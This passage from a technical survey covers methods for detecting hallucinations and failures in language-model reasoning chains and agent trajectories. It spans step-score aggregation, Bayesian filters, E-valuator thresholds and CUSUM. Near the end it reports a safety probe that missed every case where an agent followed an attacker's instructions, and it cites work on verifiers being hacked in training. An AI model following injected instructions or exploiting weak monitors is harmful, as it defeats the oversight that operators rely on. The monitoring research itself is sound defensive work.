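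Other studies found smaller differences. When Gadetsky and colleagues used their PRM to choose among eight solutions from each of three models, the last score and the product differed by at most one percentage point on average. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* tested three rules for weighting votes among complete solutions. Average accuracy was 61.1% with the minimum, 59.4% with the product and 56.9% with the mean. The minimum's lead over the product came entirely from a set of 100 logic puzzles; on the other four datasets, the two averaged 60.1% and 60.2%.

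*The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) reports that the mean of the step correctness scores works slightly better than the minimum, and that the maximum, which ignores every step except the best one, works poorly. The paper still uses the minimum by default because a single error invalidates a proof. This is reasonable for proofs, but only if the judge's lowest score marks a real error.

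*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) provides more direct evidence about detection. It scores each step by how far the model's hidden state is from those in successful runs, so a high score signals possible failure and the worst step is the one with the highest score. The table shows the AUC for detecting failed runs on five of the paper's 13 datasets.

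| Task and model | Runs | Worst step | Mean | Mean of worst three | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service, Llama-8B | 165 | 0.781 | 0.762 | 0.765 | 0.710 |
| Customer service with an open-model customer, Llama-8B | 150 | 0.810 | 0.651 | 0.725 | 0.596 |
| School mathematics, Qwen-7B | 1,319 | 0.733 | 0.754 | 0.752 | 0.718 |
| School mathematics, Qwen-32B | 300 | 0.809 | 0.840 | 0.853 | 0.656 |
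| School mathematics, Mistral-24B | 300 | 0.631 | 0.657 | 0.655 | 0.669 |

Using the worst step's score was the best rule, or tied for best, on only three of the 13 datasets. Naagarajan and Streif suggest that a wrong arithmetic answer slightly disturbs several steps, which favours averaging, whereas failed customer-service runs often contain one step where the agent gives up. The mean of the worst three steps is a sensible compromise when the kind of failure is unknown, although it lost a good deal in the second row.

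Transcript length also accounts for part of these results. On a larger set of 660 customer-service runs, the worst-step score had an AUC of 0.787, but the number of steps alone had an AUC of 0.716. When Naagarajan and Streif removed the part of the worst-step score that transcript length could predict, its AUC fell to 0.679. Failed runs were longer overall, and the maximum score over many steps tends to be higher than over a few, even when nothing has gone wrong.

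### Adding a judgment of the whole chain

A second judge that reads the complete chain can recognise a correction that the minimum step score ignores. Zhang, Gao and colleagues, in *Global-Local Confidence Fusion for Hallucination Detection in Mathematical Reasoning Task*, a paper from the AAAI 2026 conference, combine the two in a system called ConfFuse. If c is the whole-chain score and s is the lowest step score from a PRM, the combined score is

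0.75 × c + 0.25 × s

ConfFuse flags a chain if its combined score is below 0.5. Suppose the whole-chain judge gives the full canal chain 0.9 and the version that stops at step 5 0.2. Both chains have a minimum step score of 0.30, so their combined scores are 0.75 and 0.23, and ConfFuse passes the first and flags the second.

These weights give the step scores little influence. A chain with c of at least 2/3 passes even if its lowest step score is 0, and a chain with c below 1/3 is flagged even if every step scores 1. The PRM can affect the verdict only when the whole-chain judge's score falls between these thresholds.

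The whole-chain judge is a version of Qwen3-8B that writes an analysis before giving its score. The researchers trained it on 55,425 pairs of assessments. In each pair, the preferred assessment came from a larger model that had seen the reference solution, and the other came from a much smaller model that had not. The table shows results on mathematics problems from the same collections as the training data.

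| Detector | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| PRM alone | 0.880 | 0.769 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 0.878 | 0.805 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B with PRM | not reported | 0.805 |
| Trained whole-chain judge | 0.924 | 0.832 |
| Trained whole-chain judge with PRM (ConfFuse) | 0.936 | 0.859 |

Adding the PRM raised the trained judge's F1 by 2.7 points but did not improve the untrained judge's. This may be because the untrained judge's scores correlated more strongly with the PRM's (0.74, compared with 0.69 after training). The gain may be slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the weight of 0.75 using results from two of their test sets. ConfFuse is better suited to auditing finished chains than to live detection, since its main judge was trained to assess complete reasoning.

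### Finding the decisive error in a long trajectory

For agents, the most useful error to find is often the one that caused the failure. Qi and colleagues define the critical error as the earliest step at which a correct action could have turned the failure into a success. Their annotated trajectories contained 7.6 errors on average, only one of them critical. A detector that reports the first flagged step would therefore often pick the wrong one, even with a perfect step judge.

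Existing methods located the critical error in 35% to 50% of short trajectories but in fewer than 15% of long ones. Longer trajectories have more text to read and also contain more errors, so there are more wrong steps to choose from.

Qi and colleagues' method, TrajDebug, stayed above 20% on the longest trajectories. It first looks for steps that contradict the task, the history or themselves, and must quote both sides of each contradiction. It then groups repeated signs of the same error and checks whether the agent repaired the error and whether the error had a lasting effect. A language model chooses the critical error from those that remain.

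On coding tasks averaging 120 steps, TrajDebug found the critical error in 24.4% of trajectories, compared with 17.4% when the same model was prompted directly. Without the stage that tracks repairs and lasting effects, accuracy fell to 16.3%. This supports designing detectors to ignore corrected errors, although the decrease represents only seven of the 86 trajectories.

A rule that uses only a step's position can also score well on localisation. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on their customer-service data, mostly because the labelling places the error where the agent gives up if no earlier step made the goal unreachable. Only 66 of 596 failures had a decisive step that replaying the run could confirm, and on those the last-step rule did little better than chance.

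On one part of the Who&When benchmark, its 126 automatically generated trajectories, TrajDebug clearly outperforms rules that use only a step's position. It located the critical error in 48.4% of these trajectories, while the best such rule, always naming the first step, scored 15.9%. On the 58 hand-crafted trajectories, TrajDebug scored 22.4% and always naming the last step scored 12.1%, a difference of only six trajectories.

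## Estimating whether the reasoning so far has gone wrong

Rules such as the minimum and the mean don't show whether the model has corrected a mistake. To track the prefix state, a detector needs an estimate that rises when the model makes a mistake and falls when the model corrects it. A hidden Markov model filter is a standard way to compute this estimate.

### A filter with two states

The filter keeps a single number, the belief B, which is the estimated probability that the reasoning so far is hallucinated. It needs four rates:

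- a, the chance that a sound prefix becomes hallucinated at the next step
- r, the chance that a hallucinated prefix becomes sound at the next step
- f, the chance that the judge flags a step when the prefix is sound
- g, the chance that the judge flags a step when the prefix is hallucinated

At each step the filter first predicts, before looking at the judgment, how likely the prefix is to be hallucinated now:

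p = (1 − r)B + a(1 − B)

It then updates this prediction by Bayes' rule. If the judge flags the step, the new belief is

B = gp / (gp + f(1 − p))

If the judge passes the step, 1 − g replaces g and 1 − f replaces f. A flag multiplies the odds that the prefix is hallucinated by g/f, and a pass multiplies them by (1 − g)/(1 − f).

### How the label rule weakens a flag

The example judge flags 80% of hallucinated steps but only 10% of sound ones. Many steps in a hallucinated prefix are sound, like steps 4 and 5 of the canal chain, so g should be lower than 0.8.

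The label counts that Lu and colleagues published limit g. On Llama's chains, 38.80% of steps and 58.96% of prefixes are hallucinated. Even if every hallucinated step falls in a hallucinated prefix, only 38.80/58.96 = 66% of the steps in such prefixes are hallucinated. The example judge would then flag 0.66 × 0.8 + 0.34 × 0.1 = 56% of the steps in those prefixes. The table repeats the calculation for the other models and for the canal chain.

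| Chains | Hallucinated steps in hallucinated prefixes | g | A flag multiplies the odds by | A pass multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step hallucinated | 100% | 80% | 8.0 | 0.22 |
| Qwen | at most 71% | 60% | 6.0 | 0.45 |
| Llama | at most 66% | 56% | 5.6 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek | at most 50% | 45% | 4.5 | 0.61 |
| Canal chain | 33% | 33% | 3.3 | 0.74 |

The weakening is greater for passes than for flags. On Llama's chains it takes two or three passes to cancel one flag.

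Suppose a = 0.05 and r = 0.02, and the judge flags the first two steps of a Llama chain and passes the third. These rates are invented but plausible. After 23 steps they would leave 58% of chains in a hallucinated state, compared with the 73% of Llama's chains that ended with a wrong answer. In practice, one would estimate a and r by counting how often the prefix label changes in labelled chains.

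1. The belief starts at 0, so the prediction for the first step is 0.05. The flag raises it to 0.56 × 0.05 / (0.56 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.23.
2. The prediction for the second step is 0.98 × 0.23 + 0.05 × 0.77 = 0.26, and the second flag raises it to 0.66.
3. The prediction for the third step is 0.67, and the pass lowers it to 0.50.

With g = 0.8, the beliefs would have been 0.30, 0.79 and 0.45. A filter that leaves out the label rule therefore both raises and lowers its beliefs too much.

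Anyone auditing a finished chain can also use the later judgments to revise the earlier beliefs, which statisticians call smoothing. In this example, smoothing raises the first belief from 0.23 to 0.43, because the second flag supports the first, and lowers the second from 0.66 to 0.50. A live detector can't do this because the model hasn't written the later steps yet.

A single value of g also can't represent the difference between entering a hallucinated state and staying in one. The judge flags the step that introduces the mistake 80% of the time, because that step is hallucinated, but the steps after it may all be sound. Suppose the judge flags only step 3 of the canal chain. The filter with g = 0.56 gives beliefs of 0.34, 0.22 and 0.14 at steps 3 to 5, as if the model were recovering. A filter that assumes a high flag rate only at the step that introduces the mistake gives 0.31, 0.32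 and 0.33, which is closer to the truth at steps 4 and 5. But its belief doesn't fall at step 6 either, because it treats a correction like any other sound step. Detecting a recovery requires a signal that responds to corrections.

### Repeated mistakes and wrong error rates

The filter treats each judgment as new evidence. But if the second flag repeats the judge's first mistake, perhaps because both steps use the same unusual notation, it should not change the belief. The next table shows the effect of this and of two other changes to the example.

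| Case | After the first flag | After the second flag | After the pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard filter | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Second flag correctly ignored as a repeat | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Each judgment counted at half strength | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| f set to 0.02 when it is really 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

A standard filter that counts the repeated flag as new evidence reports 0.66 when it should report 0.26. Vazhentsev, Mazanov and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents*, calculate the size of this error for a simple case. They assume that K scores from one trajectory follow bell curves and that every pair has the same correlation ρ. Treating the scores as independent then overstates the evidence, measured in log-odds, by a factor of

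1 + (K − 1)ρ

With 22 scores and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 3.1. The same expression appears in the formula for effective votes, and here too it means that however many steps there are, they can't provide more evidence than 1/ρ independent steps.

For trajectories of equal length, this overstatement makes the probabilities too extreme but leaves the ranking unchanged. This may help explain why the basic method of Vazhentsev and colleagues, which adds up the evidence, had the best average ranking on coding and retrieval tasks. A version that rescales the evidence from earlier steps did better on interactive tasks, such as customer service and web browsing. Their method predicts whether an agent will succeed at its task, so these results are only indirect evidence about tracking the prefix state.

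A simpler remedy is to raise each likelihood to a power below 1. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) applies this correction to overlapping search results. The third row of the table applies a power of one half. This brings the belief after a repeated flag close to the correct 0.26, but it also weakens the first flag, which was not a repeat.

Setting f too low is worse. An operator might measure f = 0.02 on easy questions and then use the judge on hard ones, where f is 0.1. With f still set to 0.02, a flag would multiply the odds by about 27, and one flag anywhere in the chain would push the belief above one half. If the alarm threshold were one half, the filter would behave like the any-flag rule and raise a false alarm on 91% of sound 23-step chains. With the correct f, an alarm usually requires two flags within three steps of each other, and the false alarm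 rate falls to about 39% if the judge's errors are independent.

The value of g may also change along the chain. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) planted 346 false claims in a pipeline of four agents that passed text from a researcher to an analyst, a writer and a reviewer. A GPT-4o judge detected 72.0% of the claims after the first stage and 50.9% after the last. A filter that kept g at its first-stage value would increasingly treat missed errors as recoveries. It would need separate rates for different positions, as it would with Lu and colleagues' step probe, whose error rates also change along the chain.

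### A learned prefix score

Lu and colleagues avoid setting these rates by training a small predictor on the prefix labels. At each step, the predictor takes the step's hidden-state vector and the step probe's score, and returns a prefix score, the estimated probability that the reasoning so far is hallucinated. Because the previous prefix score is not an input, the predictor can take an earlier mistake into account only if the language model's hidden states still contain information about it.

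Training minimises the sum of two losses. The first, the anchor loss, compares the prefix score with the prefix label at every step:

L_anchor = (1/T) Σ w_t × BCE(prefix score, prefix label)

Here BCE is the same cross-entropy loss that PRMs use for hard labels. The weight w_t is 1 except at the last step, where it is λ_final, a larger value. The larger weight pushes the score towards the right verdict on the answer.

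The second, the synchronisation loss, applies only when the step score s is higher than the prefix score c:

L_sync = Σ max(0, s − c)² × s²

The total loss is L_anchor + λ_sync × L_sync. The second term is one-way because a low step score should not be enough by itself to mark the prefix as correct. At step 4 of the canal chain, a step score of 0.1 and a prefix score of 0.9 add nothing to L_sync. A loss that penalised differences in both directions would lower the prefix score even though the chain was still using the wrong date.

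The factor s² reduces the effect of weak flags. If the prefix score is 0.1, a step score of 0.3 adds 0.2² × 0.3² = 0.0036 to the loss, while a step score of 0.9 adds 0.8² × 0.9² = 0.52, or 144 times as much. The loss doesn't account for whether the judge is right, so a confident false flag has as much effect as a confident true one.

The anchor loss counteracts this pull, but perhaps only slightly. Suppose λ_sync is 1 and the judge gives a step score of 0.9 to a sound step in the middle of a sound 23-step chain. The prefix score that minimizes the total loss at that step is 0.78, although the label is 0. If the step score is 0.3, it is 0.05. The actual predictor uses the same weights at every step, so it cannot reach these values exactly, and a smaller λ_sync would weaken the effect. Still, the calculation shows that training can teach the predictor to reproduce the judge's confident errors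 while ignoring its less confident ones.

Lu and colleagues also want the score to change smoothly except when there is strong evidence. Neither loss penalises sudden changes, so any smoothness has to come from the labels and the hidden states.

### Local and final results

The local results cover all prefixes, and the final results cover only the last prefix of each chain, where the label is whether the answer is wrong. The table gives the AUC in percent for each, with the local figure first. ICR tracks how hidden states change, LLM-Check measures how spread out they are, and the prefix average is the simple mean of all hidden states so far.

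| Method | Llama | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICR | 81.1 / 57.4 | 75.1 / 55.9 | 83.8 / 85.6 |
| LLM-Check | 80.2 / 56.9 | 80.1 / 65.1 | 70.9 / 66.1 |
| Prefix average | 86.7 / 61.1 | 86.7 / 78.7 | 87.3 / 91.3 |
| Lu and colleagues' prefix score | 87.3 / 72.7 | 88.0 / 81.1 | 88.0 / 92.2 |

On the local measure, the prefix average is within about one percentage point of the new method and has slightly higher accuracy on Llama and DeepSeek. The new method's clearest advantage is in the final results on Llama, where it gains 11.6 points.

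On Llama, every method does much worse in the final results than in the local ones. Step position probably explains part of the drop. A score that merely rises along the chain will do fairly well locally, but the rise doesn't help when every chain is compared at its last step.

According to the paper, the method correctly identifies 78% of chains as the reasoning unfolds, which matches its final accuracy on Llama (78.0%). But 73.5% of Llama's chains end with a wrong answer, so a detector that labeled every chain as hallucinated would be right almost as often. The last two rows of the next table are rough estimates from accuracy and F1, like those for the step probe.

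| | Llama | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the final verdict | 78.0% | 76.1% | 87.5% |
| Accuracy of always giving the commoner verdict | 73.5% | 66.6% | 51.7% |
| Chains with wrong answers flagged (estimated) | 99% | 96% | 83% |
| Chains with right answers flagged (estimated) | 80% | 64% | 9% |

On Llama, the detector appears to flag nearly everything. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but with an AUC of 72.7%, the detector would then miss many wrong answers. The results on DeepSeek are much better, and the accuracy is easier to interpret because right and wrong answers are almost equally common there.

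A good final AUC doesn't prove that a score follows mistakes as they build up. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe used only the hidden state of the first step to predict whether the final answer would be right. Its AUC was 0.787, or 98% of what a probe on the full chain achieved, although the 95% interval ran from 0.634 to 0.840. The first step may contain no mistake, so the probe could be responding to the difficulty of the question. Testing whether a score follows the prefix state requires checking how the score responds when that state changes.

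### How the score responds to errors and corrections

Lu and colleagues define eight measures for this purpose and divide them into three groups. Reflex measures cover the response to the first hallucinated prefix, agility measures cover the response to a correction, and structure measures cover the length of false alarms. An alarm is a prefix score above 0.5. The last column gives the values for the Descartes chain, calculated from its published scores.

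| Group | Measure | Definition | Descartes chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex | Snap magnitude | Rise in the score at the first hallucinated prefix | 0.25 |
| Reflex | Detection lag | Steps from that prefix to the first alarm | 1 |
| Reflex | Immediate capture rate | Share of chains with a lag of 0 | not captured |
| Agility | Brake strength | Fall in the score at the correction | 0.01 |
| Agility | Lingering time | Steps for which the alarm continues after the correction | 8 |
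| Agility | Healed within 3 | Whether the alarm stops within three steps | no |
| Agility | Recovery score | 1 minus the average score on sound prefixes after the first error | 0.21 |
| Structure | False-positive length | Average length of an unbroken run of false alarms | 8 |

The score rose quickly when the confusion about Descartes' birthplace began, from 0.22 to 0.46 at step 15 and to 0.77 at step 16. It fell much more slowly after the model returned to the question at step 22, from 0.87 at that step to 0.71 at step 29, where the chain ended. At that rate, it would have needed about ten more sound steps to drop below 0.5. Lu and colleagues present this chain as a successful self-correction. The reasoning model did correct itself and reach the right answer, but the detector still classified the reasoning as hallucinated at the end.

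Some delay is reasonable, since a single sound step is weak evidence that the model has recovered. The two-state filter's estimate would fall much faster, from 0.88 to 0.44 after three passes and to 0.07 after eight. But it would fall just as fast if the model had stopped making new mistakes while still relying on an old one.

In the golf puzzle, the prefix score jumps from 0.24 to 0.52 at the false claim in step 12. That step is mislabeled, so the measures count this correct warning as a false alarm. The score then drops to about 0.45 for several steps, although the mistake is still uncorrected, and rises to 0.69 at step 24, where the labels finally change.

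Lu and colleagues report that their method does consistently well on all eight measures for Llama and Qwen, and that the prefix average does much worse than expected from its AUC. Their chart puts every measure on a scale from 0 to 100, so it is hard to tell how many steps a typical alarm lasts after a correction. The measures also need to be read together, because a detector whose score is always 0.9 has no lag and captures every error immediately, even though its alarm never stops.

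### Adding noise to the judge

Lu and colleagues call the step score noisy, but they don't test how adding noise to it changes the prefix score. Such a test would replace a known share of the step judgments with wrong ones, once at random and once in clusters, and measure the resulting false alarms, misses and delay. The closest existing experiments add noise to judges used for other purposes.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) adds random errors to a verifier that rewards a model's steps during training. The trained model's true reward was 0.821 at 5% noise, which is close to the result without noise, but fell to 0.678 at 15% and 0.641 at 30%. The damage also depended on the training method, and the reward at 15% noise was 0.083 without a safeguard that limits the size of each update. *SPECS* (2025) adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to a PRM's scores during a search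 for solutions, and the search still performed about as well as a standard search with a larger model.

These results can't be applied directly to detection, because training uses many responses and a detector sees each chain only once. Over many responses, random errors partly cancel out. Gupta and Joshi explain that the average difference in reward between right and wrong responses is the true difference multiplied by the discrimination gap, 1 − f − m. Training with the example judge would therefore get a weaker signal that still favors right responses. In detection, a few false flags close together can be enough to raise an alarm.

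Random noise is also the easiest kind to tolerate. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) corrupts the results of programming tests during training, drawing new errors each time a problem comes up. As the paper acknowledges, its experiments therefore don't cover a verifier that always misses the same kind of mistake. Such consistent errors are more dangerous for a detector because further judgments don't correct them.

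### Predicting breaks and repairs

The filter uses the same chances of entering and leaving the hallucinated state at every step, even though the text often shows which is more likely. "Correction:" at step 6 of the canal chain is an obvious example. In Reasoning State Propagation, published in September 2026, Gan and colleagues train a model to predict both chances, which they call the break and repair probabilities, from the text of each step. If V is the probability that the reasoning was valid before the step, the probability afterwards is

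V × (1 − break) + (1 − V) × repair

The next table applies this to the canal chain with invented predictions, starting from V = 0.95 before step 3.

| Step | Break | Repair | Probability of valid reasoning afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. The Suez Canal opened in 1859. | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 4. 1914 − 1859 = 55. | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| 5. Fifty-five years contain five full decades. | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
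| 6. Correction: the canal opened in 1869. | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The probability stays low while the model relies on the wrong date and rises again when the model corrects it. Neither the simple filter nor any of the aggregation rules could do both from the step judgments alone.

This structure also allows training on chains without step labels. If people have labelled a chain's steps, the loss compares each label with the probability at that step. Otherwise, it compares only the last probability with whether the answer was right, and the error signal passes back through the earlier breaks and repairs. Gan and colleagues used a fifth of PRM800K for step labels and three times as many chains with only a final label. When they stopped the final label from influencing the earlier steps, average F1 on ProcessBench fell from 65.8 to 61.8.

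That 65.8 is well above the 56.6 of a PRM trained on the step labels alone, but below the 70.5 they measured for Qwen's PRM, which had far more step labels. Setting the repair probability to zero lowered the ProcessBench score by only 1.3 points, but ProcessBench is a poor test of repairs because it only tests whether a model finds the first error. In a search for solutions, where the model has to rank partial chains that may have recovered from an error, the same change lowered accuracy from 72.2% to 68.9%.

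The trained model carries its state forward less than the name suggests. The formula above can be rewritten as

repair + κV, where κ = 1 − break − repair

so κ measures how much the previous state matters. It is 0.93 at steps 4 and 5 of the example, and also 0.93 in the filter with a = 0.05 and r = 0.02. In the trained model, the median κ was 0.092. If the probability of valid reasoning had been 50 points higher before a typical step, it would have been less than 5 points higher after it, and the difference would almost vanish after one more step.

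Gan and colleagues call this selective propagation, because some steps preserve much more of the earlier state than others. A simpler interpretation is that the model mostly evaluates each prefix from scratch. This may be fine, since the model reads the whole prefix at every step and can detect an old mistake again. But it then has to detect the same mistake repeatedly, and an error that it detects once and later misses will soon stop affecting its estimate.

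### What filtering does for noisy scores

In May 2026, Song and colleagues tested a two-state filter on real chains by using it to predict whether the final answer would be right. They tried several kinds of evidence, including numerical scores, groups of similar hidden states, and phrases in which the model checks or corrects itself.

Filtering the scores alone improved the probabilities much more reliably than the ranking. In all nine main settings, the filter's Brier score was 0.010 to 0.182 lower than that of a moving average that gives recent scores more weight. But in eight of the nine, its AUC was lower than that of the best standard baseline, which was sometimes just a combination of the score and the chain length. The probabilities also improved less consistently when compared with the calibrated last score.

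One likely reason is that each score already reflects the whole prefix, so combining the scores gives the filter little new information for ranking. Text markers did help on the hardest MATH problems, where a filter using them had an AUC 0.110 above the best standard baseline. The margin was 0.069 when the baselines included a classifier with access to the same features. On the AIME 2025 competition problems, the filter ranked no better than the baselines with any kind of evidence.

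Filtering a PRM's scores may therefore not be worthwhile for a team that only wants to send the most doubtful chains to a reviewer. It is more useful when the detector compares a probability with a fixed threshold, because the result then depends on the probability's value as well as the order of the chains.

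## Setting an alarm while the model is still reasoning

After each step, a detector that runs during the reasoning must either raise an alarm or wait. Waiting provides more evidence, but it also lets the model build on a mistake. Raising an alarm too early may stop a model that was reasoning correctly.

### Why calibrated scores don't control false alarms

As with the any-flag rule, every check is another chance for a false alarm, so a threshold that looks safe for one step can be far too loose for a chain. Calibrating the scores doesn't solve this. Calibration means that 1% of the trajectories that score 0.01 succeed, whereas the false-alarm rate is the share of successful trajectories that the detector flags. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the two are very different even with a single check. Suppose 99,000 of 100,000 trajectories score 0.005,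 the other 1,000 score 0.5, and both scores are perfectly calibrated. Then 495 of the low-scoring trajectories and 500 of the others succeed. An operator who wants a false-alarm rate of at most 1% might flag every score below 0.01, but this would flag 495 of the 995 successful trajectories, or about 50%.

### How E-valuator sets its threshold

E-valuator, which Sadhuka and colleagues introduced in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, works with scores from any judge. Its central quantity is a density ratio, which compares how often failed and successful trajectories produce the scores seen so far:

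M_t = p(scores up to step t, if the trajectory fails) / p(scores up to step t, if it succeeds)

A ratio of 5 means that this sequence of scores is five times as likely in a failed trajectory. Nobody knows these probabilities in advance, but Bayes' rule makes it possible to estimate the ratio with a classifier. If the classifier gives a probability of success p_t, and a share π of all trajectories succeed, then

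M_t = (1 − p_t)/p_t × π/(1 − π)

The full procedure is as follows:

1. Collect trajectories with the judge's score after each step and a label for whether the final output was right. Split them at random into two halves.
2. On the first half, train a separate classifier for each step number. The classifier for step 3, for example, estimates the chance of success from the first three scores.
3. Convert each estimate into a density ratio. If 60% of trajectories succeed and the classifier gives this one a 30% chance, the ratio is (0.7/0.3) × (0.6/0.4) = 3.5.
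4. In the second half, keep only the successful trajectories and record the highest ratio that each one reaches.
5. Choose a threshold that few of these maxima exceed.
6. In use, update the ratio after every step and raise an alarm when it first exceeds the threshold.

Using each trajectory's highest ratio accounts for the repeated checks. A successful trajectory triggers a false alarm at some step exactly when its highest ratio exceeds the threshold, so that ratio already reflects the trajectory's length and any correlation between its steps.

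The threshold includes a margin in case the sample is unrepresentative. With 200 successful trajectories and a target of 5%, E-valuator would let only 4 of the maxima exceed the threshold, rather than 10 (5% of the sample), to give 95% confidence that the target is met. With fewer than 59 successful trajectories, no finite threshold gives that confidence, so E-valuator never raises an alarm. Only about a quarter of Llama's chains in Lu and colleagues' data ended with the right answer, so getting 59 successful ones would take about 450 labelled chains, half of them for training the classifiers.

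If the density ratio were exact, the threshold would not need calibrating. Over successful trajectories, the exact ratio averages 1 at every step, like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair games. That gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long the games go on, so an alarm threshold of 20 would keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%. This threshold corresponds to an estimated chance of success of 4.8% if half of all trajectories succeed, but 31% if nine in ten do. A fixed cut-off on a calibrated score does not adjust for this difference.

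### Does the density ratio help?

Sadhuka and colleagues compared several methods on HotpotQA, with a tool-using agent and Claude Haiku 3.5 as the judge. The table shows results for a target false-alarm rate of 40%.

| Method | Failed trajectories flagged | Successful trajectories flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, alarm below 0.4 | 84% | 60% |
| Density ratio with a theoretical threshold | 84% | 41% |
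| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |
| Raw scores with a threshold from the maxima | 36% | 12% |

Using the raw scores produced a false alarm rate far above the target. Setting the threshold from the maximum score in each successful trajectory fixed this, but the detector then caught less than half as many failures as E-valuator.

The difference between 78% and 36% overstates the benefit of the density ratio, because the last method had a false-alarm rate of only 12% when 40% was allowed. The first and last rows use the same scores with different thresholds. Randomly assigning each trajectory one of these two thresholds, in the right proportion, could match E-valuator's 31% false-alarm rate and would catch 55% of failures. A single threshold between the two might catch more. The density ratio's advantage at that false-alarm rate is therefore probably no more than 23 percentage points.

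Stopping failed trajectories early also saves computation. On MATH, E-valuator kept 86% of the original correct answers while using 84% of the tokens. Because it lost some correct answers, tokens per correct answer fell by only about 2%. The other methods needed more than 98% of the tokens to keep a similar share of correct answers.

A simpler method may do about as well when the judge is good. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) calibrated a single threshold on the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and compared it with E-valuator on the same scores. On MATH solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B, the single threshold was competitive and raised its alarms about halfway through a solution, much earlier than E-valuator. Sadhuka and colleagues had instead found that E-valuator was faster.

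The difference may come partly from the judge, since the earlier MATH experiment used a PRM from the Math-Shepherd project, which relied on Monte Carlo labels. It may also come from how the delay was measured. Schirmer and colleagues averaged the delay only over the wrong solutions that a method caught, and E-valuator caught more of them. Catching additional, harder cases late raises this average even if the method catches the easy cases just as quickly.

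The choice of judge mattered more than the choice of method. With about 30% false alarms, detectors that used the PRM caught more than 90% of Mistral's wrong solutions, while those that used Mistral's own token probabilities caught about half.

An operator who worries more about misses can calibrate on failed trajectories instead. Schirmer and colleagues choose the threshold so that, for example, at most 10% of failed trajectories pass without an alarm. This controls the miss rate but no longer controls the false-alarm rate, which was high when they set a low miss rate.

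### What the guarantee requires

E-valuator's guarantee applies only if the calibration trajectories resemble those the detector is used on. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, ran into this problem with a monitor that stops coding agents when they seem likely to fail. They set its threshold from the highest scores of 90 successful runs, aiming to stop at most 5% of successful runs. It stopped 1.0% of successful runs on one benchmark and 27.8% on another, although its AUC was about the same on both (0.62 and 0.61).

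Longer runs explain part of the increase. The median successful run had 13 steps on the first benchmark and 16 on the second. But the monitor checks only every third step, so a typical run got four checks instead of three, and one extra check can't account for most of the increase. The scores of successful runs must have changed as well. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a similar result for a probe that monitors agents for harmful actions, where thresholds set for 10% false alarms produced 18.7% to 20.0%.

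Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only the average over all trajectories. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate overall could have a rate of 1% on the easiest 80% of questions and 21% on the hardest 20%. People who mostly ask hard questions would then see false alarms at about four times the target rate.

The labels also determine what counts as a false alarm. E-valuator labels each chain by its final outcome, so it would count an alarm at step 3 of the canal chain as false, because the model later corrects the date and gives the right answer. Controlling the chain false-alarm rate A would require labels for whether each chain contains a hallucination. The procedure works with any yes-or-no label, but people would have to read the chains, which takes much more work than checking the final answers.

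A low false-alarm rate also doesn't guarantee detection. Gao's probe had an AUC of 0.92, but at the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 test cases in which the agent carried out an attacker's instructions.

### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

E-valuator predicts whether a trajectory will fail. A hallucination detector has a slightly different task, because a chain can start well and go wrong partway through. Statisticians have studied this problem since at least the 1950s, when manufacturers wanted to notice quickly that a machine had started to produce faulty parts. The standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running total W of the evidence for a change:

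W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + ln(chance of this judgment after the change / chance before it))

The detector raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. On one of Llama's chains, the example judge flags sound prefixes at a rate of 0.1 and hallucinated ones at the rate of 0.56 estimated earlier. A flag therefore adds ln(0.56/0.1) = 1.72 to W, and a pass subtracts 0.72. If h = ln(100) = 4.6 and the judge's errors are independent, false alarms will be at least 100 sound steps apart on average. The next table shows W over eight invented judgments.

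| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | pass | pass | flag | pass | flag | flag | pass | flag |
| W | 0 | 0 | 1.72 | 1.01 | 2.73 | 4.45 | 3.74 | 5.46 |

The alarm comes at step 8. An ordinary running total, which can go below zero, would have reached only 4.03 by then because of the two passes at the start. The difference grows with the number of sound steps before the mistake. Twenty of them lower an ordinary total by 9.4 on average, which later flags would first have to offset. CUSUM avoids this by resetting to zero whenever its total would go negative.

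*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) compares CUSUM with the older Shewhart chart, which uses only the latest observation. With a yes-or-no judge, the Shewhart chart amounts to the any-flag rule. It has the best chance of catching a change at the moment it happens, but it ignores earlier evidence, so it does worse when each observation provides little information.

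In *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) used CUSUM to detect when a model settles on an answer, not when it goes wrong. After each reasoning step, they asked the model for its current answer and measured how uncertain the model was about it. Stopping when CUSUM detected a lasting drop in uncertainty saved 11.1% of tokens and gave higher accuracy than two other stopping methods. Hallucinations may be harder to detect this way because a model can be confident about a false statement.

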